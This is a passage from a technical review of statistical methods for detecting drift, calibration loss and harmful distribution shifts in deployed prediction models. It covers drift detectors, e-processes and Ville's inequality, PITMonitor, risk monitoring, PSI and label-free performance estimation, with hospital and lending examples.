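In the simulations, Davis and colleagues knew when the drift had begun. The system detected it accurately, and the windows it suggested for updating the model consisted mainly of cases from after the change. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes the system as highly accurate in a variety of such tests. The system also detected calibration drift in case studies of clinical models, but those results are harder to judge because hospital records don't include when a drift began.

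ADWIN reacts only to change, so it raises no alarm if a model was miscalibrated from the start and stays equally miscalibrated. Its bound also assumes independent values, but successive calibration errors are closely correlated because they come from almost the same curve. The setting δ therefore no longer limits the false-alarm rate, and a hospital would have to choose δ by simulation.

A single curve for all patients also does not show which patients receive poor predictions. *Emerging algorithmic bias* used data-driven surveillance to maintain models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models were trained on operations from 2013, and the surveillance covered 2014 to 2023. Following current practice, it monitored and updated each model for the patient population as a whole, so it also could not show which patients received poor predictions.

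### What happens when false alarms are equalised

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare detectors, mostly on streams of classification errors, so they are evidence about detecting a loss of accuracy, not a loss of calibration. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) used four kinds of simulated stream, with ten streams of each kind and 20,000 cases in each stream. In two kinds (SEA and STAGGER), the relation between inputs and outcomes changed halfway through. In the third only the inputs changed, and in the fourth nothing changed. At default settings, the three standard detectors performed as follows.

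| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Missed changes | Delay when detected (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | 56 to 5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21 to 660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90 to 690 |

Comparing detectors at their default settings is unfair because the defaults differ in sensitivity. Oda therefore tuned each detector on separate streams without drift until it raised no false alarms there. DDM raised false alarms at every setting tried, which is consistent with the weakness in its rule. Page-Hinkley avoided them only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in the SEA data. ADWIN missed 60% of those changes after the same tuning. Page-Hinkley's good result at its default setting therefore depended on accepting some false alarms.

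Even after tuning, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Retraining after such an alarm used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, whereas retraining after a STAGGER change raised it from 60.4% to 86.2%. Users cannot tell which kind of change has occurred from an alarm based only on errors. Oda's detector, which tests separately for a change in the inputs and a change in their relation to the outcome, identified the kind of change correctly every time and raised no false alarms in 40 runs. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 9%, and Oda designed both the detector and the test.

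### Why the rankings disagree

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about DDM. They ran ten detectors at default settings on 16 streams. DDM and Page-Hinkley limited false alarms well but reacted slowly. ADWIN caught the most changes but was more prone to false alarms.

Much of the disagreement may come from which model's errors the detector monitors. Iovine and colleagues showed this effect with three models that keep learning as cases arrive, on one stream with gradual drift. The score in the table, where higher is better, is the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of drifts detected.

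| Model that supplies the errors | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows with the stream | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree, which also replaces outdated branches | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM ranks first with naive Bayes and last with the Hoeffding tree. It averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with naive Bayes and 1,408 with the Hoeffding tree. A model that keeps learning changes its own error rate, which can look like drift when there is none or erase the signs of real drift before the detector has enough evidence. These results may not apply to models that stay fixed between updates, as many deployed models do, including most clinical ones, because their errors remain high after a harmful change. For their main benchmark, Iovine and colleagues used one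 simple model throughout, which predicts the most common outcome among recent cases with similar inputs.

A detector's score also depends on how long after a drift an alarm can still count as a detection. Suppose a detector raises alarms 300, 800 and 1,500 cases after a sudden drift. Iovine and colleagues count the first alarm within a set window as a true detection, later ones within it as repeats, and any outside it as false. Their overall score multiplies the share of drifts detected by the share of non-repeated alarms that are true, and by one minus the delay as a fraction of the window. With a window of 1,000 cases, the detector scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With a window of 2,000, the third alarm becomes a repeat and the score rises to 1 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.85. With a window of 200, the detector scores zero because it raised no alarm in time.

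Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, also use a window, but for a gradual drift it runs from the start of the drift to a fixed time after its end. Their precision measure counts every alarm in the window as correct. With a window of 1,000 cases, two of the three alarms in the example are correct, for a precision of 67%, while Iovine and colleagues would report that half the alarms were false. A published false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the window and how repeated alarms were counted. The denominator also varies. Oda uses the number of runs, Iovine and colleagues use the number of alarms, and Cerqueira and colleagues use the amount of time.

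### Artificial drifts and real ones

Researchers can judge whether a detector's alarm is correct only if they know when the drift happened, which they seldom do with real data. Most studies therefore generate artificial streams in which the rule that produces the data changes at a chosen moment. Cerqueira and colleagues instead took seven real data sets, shuffled each one to remove any existing drift, and inserted changes at random points. They removed cases of one class, relabelled a class, reordered the features, or dropped cases with high values of one feature. They tested both sudden and gradual versions of these changes and repeated each test 50 times.

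Two less familiar detectors, STEPD and SEED, gave the most consistent results. STEPD compares the model's recent accuracy with its overall accuracy, and SEED compares short-term with long-term statistics. When a class was suddenly relabelled, SEED had an average rank of 1.1 and STEPD 2.4, against 7.1 for ADWIN, 9.9 for DDM and 10.1 for Page-Hinkley. For each of the seven data sets, Cerqueira and colleagues tuned the detectors on the other six before testing them. Tuning improved most detectors and accounted for much of STEPD's success, but Page-Hinkley ranked near the bottom with or without it. Most detectors did worse on gradual drifts, both in this study and in the benchmark of Iovine and colleagues.

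Shuffling makes the date of the drift certain but also removes seasons, weekly cycles and runs of similar cases. These patterns can trigger false alarms, so a detector may raise more of them in a hospital than on shuffled data. The benchmark also assumes that every outcome arrives immediately. When Oda tested the new detector with outcomes arriving 1,000 or 2,000 cases late, it found changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes exactly that many cases later.

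## How can a model be monitored indefinitely without constant false alarms?

Suppose a hospital tests its model's calibration every day on that day's patients, at the usual 5% level. If the model stays calibrated and the days are independent, a false alarm comes every 20 days on average, and the chance of a year without one is 0.95^365, or about 7 in a billion. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each day's data, makes false alarms rarer, but one is still certain to come eventually. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) trace back to the 1940s warnings about such repeated testing, which the statistician F. J. Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

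The hospital could apply a Bonferroni correction for 365 tests, but the guarantee would end with the year. To monitor indefinitely, it would have to give later tests ever smaller shares of the 5%, for instance in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th test. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on simulated yes-or-no data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). The method controlled false alarms but lost a lot of statistical power, because successive tests share nearly all their data.

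### Evidence as winnings

A better method treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the model at the model's own odds. Suppose the model gives every patient a 10% risk of death, and the rival hypothesis is that the risk is 20%. The gambler starts with one unit and stakes everything on each patient in turn. Each outcome multiplies the winnings by its probability under the rival hypothesis, divided by its probability under the model:

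- A death multiplies them by 0.20/0.10 = 2.
- A survival multiplies them by 0.80/0.90 = 8/9.

If the model is right, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. An e-value is any non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Multiplying the factors case by case gives an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often anyone inspects it. After 50 patients, the e-process is 0.16 if five have died, as the model predicts, 9 if ten have died, and 47 if twelve have died.

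The hospital raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 20. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that this ever happens while the null hypothesis is true:

P(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This is because a gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes fair bets has at most 1 unit on average, whatever the rule for stopping. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 units, and this happens with probability P, the average is at least 20P, so P is at most 1/20. The gambler already checks the total after every patient, so constant inspection cannot push the false-alarm rate above 5%.

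The true false alarm rate is usually lower than the 5% limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the difference. In this example, the chance of a false alarm is 1 divided by the average winnings when a false alarm occurs. One death can at most double the winnings, so they are between 20 and 40 at that moment, and the chance is between 2.5% and 5%. A hospital that commits to stopping after a fixed number of patients can use a lower threshold and detect more, but it loses the guarantee if it continues past that number.

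### How long detection takes

According to Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, the average time to an alarm is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth in the logarithm of the evidence per case. If the true risk is 20%, that growth is

0.2 · ln 2 + 0.8 · ln(8/9) = 0.044,

and ln 20 / 0.044 is about 67 patients. The exact average is somewhat higher, though no more than 83, because the evidence jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Individual delays vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 60 patients.

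A single test on a preset sample needs about 70 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 20%, while the e-process needs roughly 110. But the e-process lets the hospital check the results at any time and keep monitoring for as long as it likes.

The choice of rival hypothesis also affects whether and how quickly an alarm is raised. If the true risk is 15%, a bet on 20% takes about 780 patients to reach the threshold, while a bet on 15% takes about 245. If the true risk is below 14.5%, the bet on 20% loses on average and may never raise an alarm, so it is also useless for detecting a fall in risk.

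The gambler can cover both a rise and a fall in risk by putting half the stake on 20% and half on 5%. This adds at most about 16 patients to the average delay when the risk rises to 20%. Ramdas and colleagues explain that an average of e-values is itself an e-value, even if all of them use the same data, as long as the analyst fixes the weights in advance. Valentin uses the same property to combine checks of several prediction intervals without a Bonferroni correction. But if only one of ten intervals is faulty, its e-value has to reach nearly 200 before the average reaches 20.

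If the hospital accepts a true risk of up to 12%, the gambler can bet at odds based on 12% instead of 10%. The average factor is then at most 1 for every acceptable risk, but detecting a risk of 20% takes about 116 patients instead of 67.

### When the change comes late

These delays assume that the model was wrong from the first patient. If it is calibrated for 1,000 patients before the risk doubles, the logarithm of the evidence falls by an average of 0.037 per patient over that period, to about −37. The evidence then has to recover all of that loss before it can reach the threshold.

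One solution is to divide the initial stake among many bets, each starting at a different patient. The bet that starts at patient τ can receive a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)), because these shares add up to 1 over an endless series. A bet that starts at patient 1,001 receives about one millionth of the stake, so it has to multiply its share about 20 million times to raise an alarm on its own. This takes fewer patients than the figure suggests, because winnings grow exponentially once the model is wrong.

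The other solution gives up the lifetime guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any test reaches its threshold. If each test has a threshold of 1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 cases apart on average. For the bets in this example, the method is the same as Page's cumulative sum applied to the logarithms of the factors.

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Average delay after 1,000 calibrated patients |
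|---|---|---|
| One bet from the first patient | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | About 900 patients |
| Stake divided among start times | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | About 380 patients |
| New test at every patient, threshold 1,000 | At least 1,000 patients apart on average | About 160 patients |

A hospital that can cheaply investigate an occasional false alarm may reasonably prefer the last method.

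### PITMonitor

The bets so far need a rival hypothesis about the risk. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents PITMonitor, which learns what to bet on from the data. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the position of each outcome within its predicted distribution. Its null hypothesis is that the PIT values are independent and always follow the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. For each new outcome, it goes through five steps:

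1. Compute the PIT value and find its rank among all PIT values so far.
2. Turn the rank into a number p between 0 and 1. If the tenth value is the third smallest of the ten, p is a random number between 0.2 and 0.3. While nothing changes, every rank is equally likely and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Bet on p with a histogram of 100 bins, each of which starts with a count of one. The payoff is 100 times the share of the total count in the bin where p falls. If the total is 400, a bin with a count of 12 pays 3 and a bin with a count of 1 pays 0.25.
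4. Update the evidence with M_t = e_t · (M_{t−1} + w_t), where e_t is the payoff and w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)). This short formula divides the stake among all possible start times, as described above.
5. Add p to the histogram, and raise an alarm if M_t has reached 20.

If p is spread evenly, the average payoff is 1 whatever the histogram looks like, so Ville's inequality applies. After a change, new PIT values tend to cluster in particular parts of the ranking, so the histogram fills up there and the payoffs rise above 1. After an alarm, PITMonitor also estimates when the change began by finding the point after which the values of p look least evenly spread.

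Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, an artificial stream for regression models. A neural network predicted a normal distribution for each outcome. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 cases before the drift and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams. ADWIN, the adaptive-window detector, raised one in 0.9% and was faster at detecting every kind of drift.

| Kind of drift | Average delay, PITMonitor | Average delay, ADWIN |
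|---|---|---|
| Sudden, everywhere | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Gradual over 500 cases, everywhere | 189 cases | 27 cases |
| Local, spreading in three sudden steps | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

Both detectors found the drift in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. PITMonitor dated the sudden drift to within 1.2 cases on average and the gradual one to within 6.8, but was off by about 1,800 cases for the spreading drift. The other detectors also ran at their default settings, some of which suited this stream badly. DDM raised false alarms in 9.2% of streams and Page-Hinkley in 99.6%.

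On this evidence, ADWIN is the better choice for a stream of similar length and type. PITMonitor's advantage is its guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within 5%, however long the stream runs. ADWIN's 0.9% applies to 2,500 cases, and if false alarms continued at that rate, about 60% of streams would have one within 250,000 cases. PITMonitor is also meant to detect a loss of calibration that leaves the size of the errors unchanged, but these drifts offered little chance to test this. ADWIN's fast alarms suggest that they made the errors larger.

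Like ADWIN, PITMonitor detects only change, so it raises no alarm about a model that has predicted half the true risk in every case since deployment. Correcting that model can set off an alarm, even though its calibration has improved. Farran suggests comparing histograms of the PIT values before and after the change to see whether calibration got better or worse.

A long stable period weakens PITMonitor in two ways. First, the histogram holds so many evenly spread values that new ones barely change it. Suppose that after a change every p falls in the upper half of the range. By Farran's formula, 100 cases later a new case is expected to multiply the evidence by about 1.04 if the stable period lasted 2,500 cases, but by only 1.001 if it lasted 100,000. Second, the new PIT values join the pool that determines the ranks, so later ones look less unusual over time. If the evidence has not reached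 20 before this signal fades, PITMonitor may never raise an alarm. Using fewer bins or resetting the histogram periodically may help.

Podkopaev and Ramdas had found similar weaknesses in a related monitor based on ranks. It missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because it had no earlier cases to compare with. It also responded similarly to slow drift whether or not the drift was harmful.

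### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a monitor that raises an alarm only if a model's average loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. Later work calls it supervised risk monitoring, where "risk" means average loss and "supervised" means that it needs true outcomes. The loss can be any measure with fixed limits, such as the error rate or the Brier score. The method has four steps:

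1. Choose a tolerance ε, for example five percentage points of accuracy.
2. Use the test data from before deployment to compute an upper confidence limit U on the model's original average loss.
3. After each new outcome, compute a lower confidence limit L_t on the average loss since deployment. This limit has to hold at all times simultaneously, and methods related to the bets above supply it.
4. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε.

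If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds however the loss drifts, as long as the cases are independent and the analyst uses a version of L_t that allows for a changing average. The Python library MAPIE includes the method. In its example *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, U is an error rate of 8% and the alarm threshold is 13%. The monitor raises an alarm for a sudden shift and for a slow one, but not for a stable stream.

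The method can distinguish harmful changes from those that only look serious. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, set a tolerance of ten percentage points, and then distorted the images. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently raise an alarm. Shifting the digits within the image did, although this arguably looks the least harmful of the three distortions to a human.

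The tolerance applies to loss, not calibration. The table shows how three monitors would respond to changes in the hospital models from earlier sections. Model B is calibrated and predicts a risk of 5% or 30% for each patient, and model C predicts half those risks. "Silent" means no alarms other than false ones. For PITMonitor, the table assumes the usual adaptation to yes-or-no outcomes, which draws the PIT value at random from the part of the scale assigned to the outcome.

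| Situation | Bets against the stated probabilities | PITMonitor | Risk monitoring with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C halves every risk, in testing and in use | Can raise an alarm | Silent | Silent |
| Somebody corrects model C while it is in use | Silent from then on | Can raise an alarm | Silent |
| A new drug halves deaths in model B's 30% group | Can raise an alarm | Can raise an alarm, but the signal is weak | Silent, because the score improves |
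| Half of all patients now belong to model B's 30% group | Silent | Silent | Can raise an alarm, although every prediction is right |

Risk monitoring is also slow to detect deterioration after a model has performed well for a long time, because L_t concerns the average since deployment. Suppose the alarm threshold is an error rate of 18%, and a model's error rate rises from 10% to 30%. The average since deployment takes another 667 cases to reach 18% if the change comes after 1,000 cases, and another 6,667 if it comes after 10,000. The confidence limit delays the alarm further.

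*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured this further delay with one true outcome per step. For an image classifier on increasingly noisy images, the average loss crossed the limit at step 600, and the supervised monitor raised an alarm at about step 800. For a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200, the average loss crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 530. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing only 5% would have lengthened the delays.

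Other methods avoid averaging over the whole deployment. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) use bets to detect when the loss exceeds a limit. Zhang and colleagues class this among methods that track the current loss. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats detecting a harmful shift as a change-detection problem and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

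### A robot that drifts

Valentin tested an e-process on a simulated robot that finds its position from noisy distance measurements to beacons. A particle filter represented the robot's possible positions as a cloud of 500 weighted points. The robot drifted steadily in one direction, but the filter's motion model omitted this drift, so the cloud could be too narrow or in the wrong place.

At each step, the monitor picked a random direction, computed a 90% interval for the robot's position along it, and checked whether the true position fell inside. It then bet that the intervals contained the true position less than 90% of the time. If the rival hypothesis were that they contained it 80% of the time, a miss would double the evidence and a hit would multiply it by 8/9, as in the hospital example. Valentin ran 20 simulations of 500 steps at each of three levels of drift, with an alarm threshold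 of 20.

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | None |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | About 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | About 143 |

Alarms became earlier and more frequent as the drift increased, but 11 of the 20 runs with the highest drift raised none. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be from about 23% to 68%. Some of the runs without an alarm may not have been failures, because the beacons keep correcting the filter and its intervals may have stayed close to 90% coverage. With a rival hypothesis of 80% coverage, the evidence against 90% coverage would grow on average only if actual coverage fell below about 85.5%. Still, 500 steps without an alarm would be weak evidence that a robot's position estimates are trustworthy.

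Valentin treats the absence of alarms at half the baseline drift as a sign that the monitor controls false alarms. The filter was still slightly wrong in those runs, so they do not measure the false-alarm rate directly. Even with no drift, 20 runs without an alarm would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The guarantee therefore depends on Ville's inequality and its assumptions, and the experiment adds little support.

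### Dependence between cases

The robot's successive positions are closely related, so the tests for independent forecasts in earlier sections would not apply. An e-process can handle such data, but it needs calibration that holds at every step, not just on average. Given everything that has happened so far, the next 90% interval must have a 90% chance of containing the true position.

Suppose a hospital's model gives every patient a 10% risk all year, while the true risk is 20% during a three-month flu season and 6.7% in the other nine months. If patient numbers are steady, the model is calibrated over the year as a whole. But a bet on 20% that starts with the flu season will probably reach the threshold within a few hundred patients. The model is miscalibrated in those months, but the alarm is false if the monitor is meant to test calibration over the year, and Ville's inequality does not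 limit how often such alarms occur. PITMonitor has a similar problem, because its null hypothesis requires independent PIT values with an unchanging distribution. Farran warns that other patterns in the data may raise its long-run false-alarm rate. Tests on FriedmanDrift could not show this because its streams were stable before the drift.

The guarantee can also fail when outcomes arrive at different times. If the hospital enters deaths at once but survivals only on day thirty, five early deaths would multiply the evidence by 32 and set off an alarm before any survivals had been entered to lower it. The hospital can prevent this by waiting until day thirty to enter deaths as well, but alarms then come up to a month later.

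## What can be detected before the outcomes are known?

A lender may wait one to three years to learn whether a consumer loan is repaid (Solozobov, 2026, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*). The applicants' features and the model's predictions are available immediately, so most early monitoring compares recent inputs with a reference sample from the time of testing. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) states the null hypothesis as P_old(X) = P_new(X), which includes the inputs X but not the outcome Y. The monitor raises an alarm when some measure of the difference between the two distributions exceeds a threshold.

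### The population stability index

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a feature, or the model's predictions, into k bins. With q_j for the share of reference cases in bin j and P_j for the share of recent cases,

PSI = Σ_j (P_j − q_j) · ln(P_j / q_j).

The PSI is zero if the two samples have the same shares. Suppose the share of patients to whom the hospital's model B gives a 30% risk rises from 20% to 50%. The PSI of its predictions is then 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.2) − 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.42. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) quotes a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper threshold at 0.2, which is also a common alarm level.

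These limits are not adjusted for sample size. For small differences, each term of the PSI is close to (P_j − q_j)²/q_j. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is very large, P_j varies around q_j with variance q_j(1 − q_j)/n, where n is the number of recent cases. Each term then averages (1 − q_j)/n, and the terms for all k bins add up to (k − 1)/n. With ten bins, the PSI averages about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 cases, just below the alarm level, and 0.045 for 200 cases. If the reference sample has only m cases, the average rises to 9 × (1/n + 1/m).

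Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. Singh drew each day's batch at random from census records with 14 features, and used ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2.

| Cases per day | Average PSI expected from noise | Days with an alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 1.6 |

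The noise formula explains the first row. At 50 cases, each feature has about a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2, so at least one of 14 independent features almost certainly will. At 100 cases, the chance per feature is only about 2%, which would give about seven days with an alarm rather than 29. Rare categories are a likely reason for the difference. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that when a category is missing from the day's batch, P_j is zero and the PSI is infinite. Software usually replaces the zero with a small number, but the PSI can still be large. Singh also does not state how the 14 features combine into one daily alarm.

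Simulation gives a better threshold. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe drawing many samples of size n from the reference shares, computing the PSI of each, and setting the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. With ten bins, the threshold is about 17/n, or 0.34 for 50 cases and 0.0017 for 10,000.

### Other tests on the inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which Valentin applies to PIT values, can also compare a feature's old and recent values. For each value, the test compares the shares of the two samples at or below it, then takes the largest gap. With n old values and m recent ones, a gap above 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) is significant at the 5% level. If a monitor tests 14 independent features every day at this level, it raises at least one false alarm on 51% of days.

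Like a test of exact calibration, the KS test can detect trivial differences when samples are large. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, men make up 50% of 100,000 customers when the model is developed and 50.5% of another 100,000 later. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15% if the first 50% is treated as exact. Allowing for its sampling error raises the p-value to only about 2.5%.

Tests on single features also miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are over 65 and half have diabetes. At first the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of patients. Later, every patient over 65 has diabetes and no younger patient does. Neither feature's own distribution has changed, so the PSI and the KS test don't detect the shift.

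Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects this change by comparing whole records. It needs a function s that measures how similar two records are. With X and X′ for two random old records and Z and Z′ for two random new ones,

MMD² = E[s(X, X′)] + E[s(Z, Z′)] − 2 · E[s(X, Z)].

If s is 1 for identical records and 0 otherwise, the three averages in the example are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so MMD² is 0.25. Without a change, it would be zero. In practice, s usually falls smoothly as the distance between records grows. The analyst estimates how large a value chance alone could produce by shuffling the old and new records together many times and recomputing MMD² each time.

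One can also train a classifier to tell old records from new and measure its AUC on records it has not seen. If the two samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than 0.5 on average. In the example, the best classifier labels a record "new" when age and diabetes match, and its AUC is 0.75.

### Identical inputs, opposite outcomes

No test run before the outcomes are known can rule out a loss of accuracy or calibration. Suppose a model gives 500 new patients a 90% risk of death and another 500 a 10% risk. In world A, 450 patients in the first group die and 50 in the second, as predicted. In world B, the same 1,000 patients have the opposite outcomes, so 50 die in the first group and 450 in the second. The model classifies 90% of patients correctly in world A and 10% in world B.

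A monitor without outcomes can use only the reference data, the new records and the model's predictions. These are the same in both worlds, so the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in each. If its false-alarm rate in world A is at most 5%, its chance of detecting the failure in world B is also at most 5%, no matter how many records are collected.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a model's accuracy on new data cannot in general be determined from old labelled data and new inputs alone. If nothing is assumed about the model, further assumptions must determine P(Y | X), the relation between features and outcome, in the new data. Anyone who knew that relation could also build the best possible model for the new data, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that model.

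Solozobov illustrated the limit with 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. Changing the applicants' features raised the PSI by up to 1.84 for the features and up to 0.92 for the model's scores. Changing only the outcomes had no effect on any of the four monitored measures in any period, because none of them uses outcomes. In Oda's simulated streams, a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones also missed every change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

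### Alarms about harmless shifts

The size of an input shift can be a poor guide to how much harm it does, as Model B shows. The only information the table gives about each patient is Model B's prediction, which is either 5% or 30%.

| Change | Share of patients at 30% | PSI | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new drug halves deaths in the 30% group | 20%, as before | 0 | 0.03 |
| An epidemic doubles the death rate (label shift) | 24.4% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
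| A geriatric ward opens (covariate shift) | 50% | 0.42 | 0 |

The third change is the only one that sets off an alarm and the only one that leaves the model calibrated. A real epidemic would probably also affect other features, such as temperatures and test results.

Harmless shifts are common in practice. Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply-chain models, where every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered to the business. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on pre-2018 hospital records to predict death within 14 days. The inputs shifted in the following years, but the model's performance hardly fell.

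Input alarms are more useful for finding faults in the data. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and many appear riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. A PSI alarm would reveal this long before any loan defaulted. But the alarm does not indicate how much harm the fault does. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that losing a group of columns may have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating another feature may do substantial damage.

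### What further assumptions make possible

If only the mix of patients has changed, old outcomes are enough to estimate calibration on new patients. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the calibration loss on the new data equals the loss on the old data after weighting each old case by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

In the earlier example, half of model B's 5% group were older patients with a true risk of 8%, and the other half were younger patients with a true risk of 2%. When the older patients' share grows to three quarters, each older patient in the old data gets a weight of 1.5 and each younger one 0.5, which raises the weighted death rate to 6.5%. The hospital learns before any new patient's outcome is known that its 5% predictions are now too low. A classifier that separates old records from new can supply the weights, because the odds it gives that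 a record is new are proportional to w(x).

The estimate assumes that the old death rates still apply. The old group must also include enough patients of every kind that now appears, a condition that *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls positivity. If older patients had made up only 5% of the old group, each would get a weight of 15, and 1,000 patients from that group would give an estimate about as precise as one from 88 unweighted patients.

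*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) assumes label shift instead. In model B's original data, 60% of the patients who died and 15.6% of the survivors were in the 30% group. If these shares stay the same and 24.4% of new patients are in that group, the new death rate π must satisfy 0.6π + 0.156(1 − π) = 0.244, which gives 20%.

Under covariate shift, the same 24.4% would imply a death rate of 11.1%, and model B would still be calibrated. We can't tell from the records which estimate is right. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no single method works for both kinds of shift.

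Some methods use the model's own confidence instead. If its probabilities are calibrated, the average of p(1 − p) over new cases estimates its Brier score. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) warns that confidence-based estimates assume calibrated probabilities and no concept drift, so they cannot serve as evidence of calibration. Garg and colleagues' method does not need calibrated probabilities. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases, then estimates the new error rate as the share of new cases below the threshold. In their experiments with images and text, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but their theorem implies that it must fail for some shifts. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends comparing estimates from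 several confidence scores and treating large disagreements as a sign of a more severe shift.

### Detecting harm with a model of the errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted supervised risk monitoring, which tracks a model's average loss, to data without outcomes. A second model learns which cases the first one tends to get wrong:

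1. Train the second model on labelled cases to predict the size of the first model's error from the features.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a cut-off for predicted error and flag every case above it. The cut-off should catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags, cases whose true error is small, below a set share of all flags, such as 20%.
3. In use, flag new cases in the same way and compute a lower confidence limit on the share flagged since deployment.
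4. Subtract the share of false flags found in testing, and raise an alarm if the result is clearly above the original share of correctly flagged cases.

Suppose that in testing the second model flags 10% of cases, with large errors in 8% of all cases and false flags in the other 2%. If it later flags 15%, and false flags are still at most 2% of all cases, then at least 13% of cases have large errors. The guarantee against false alarms depends on that 2% limit. If the extra flagged cases are patients who look difficult but whose outcomes the model predicts well, the alarm is false. If a new drug changes the outcomes but not the features, the flags don't change and there is no alarm.

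Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on about 7,300 artificial shifts in four data sets. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead of using flags detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The researchers created the shifts by removing most members of certain groups from the first model's training data and later bringing them back. This suited the method because the second model could learn about these groups from separate data.

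In a harder test on US census data, models trained on one state's 2014 data predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 in other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. An alarm was therefore strong evidence of harm in this test, but the method missed too many harmful shifts for the lack of an alarm to be more than weak evidence of safety.

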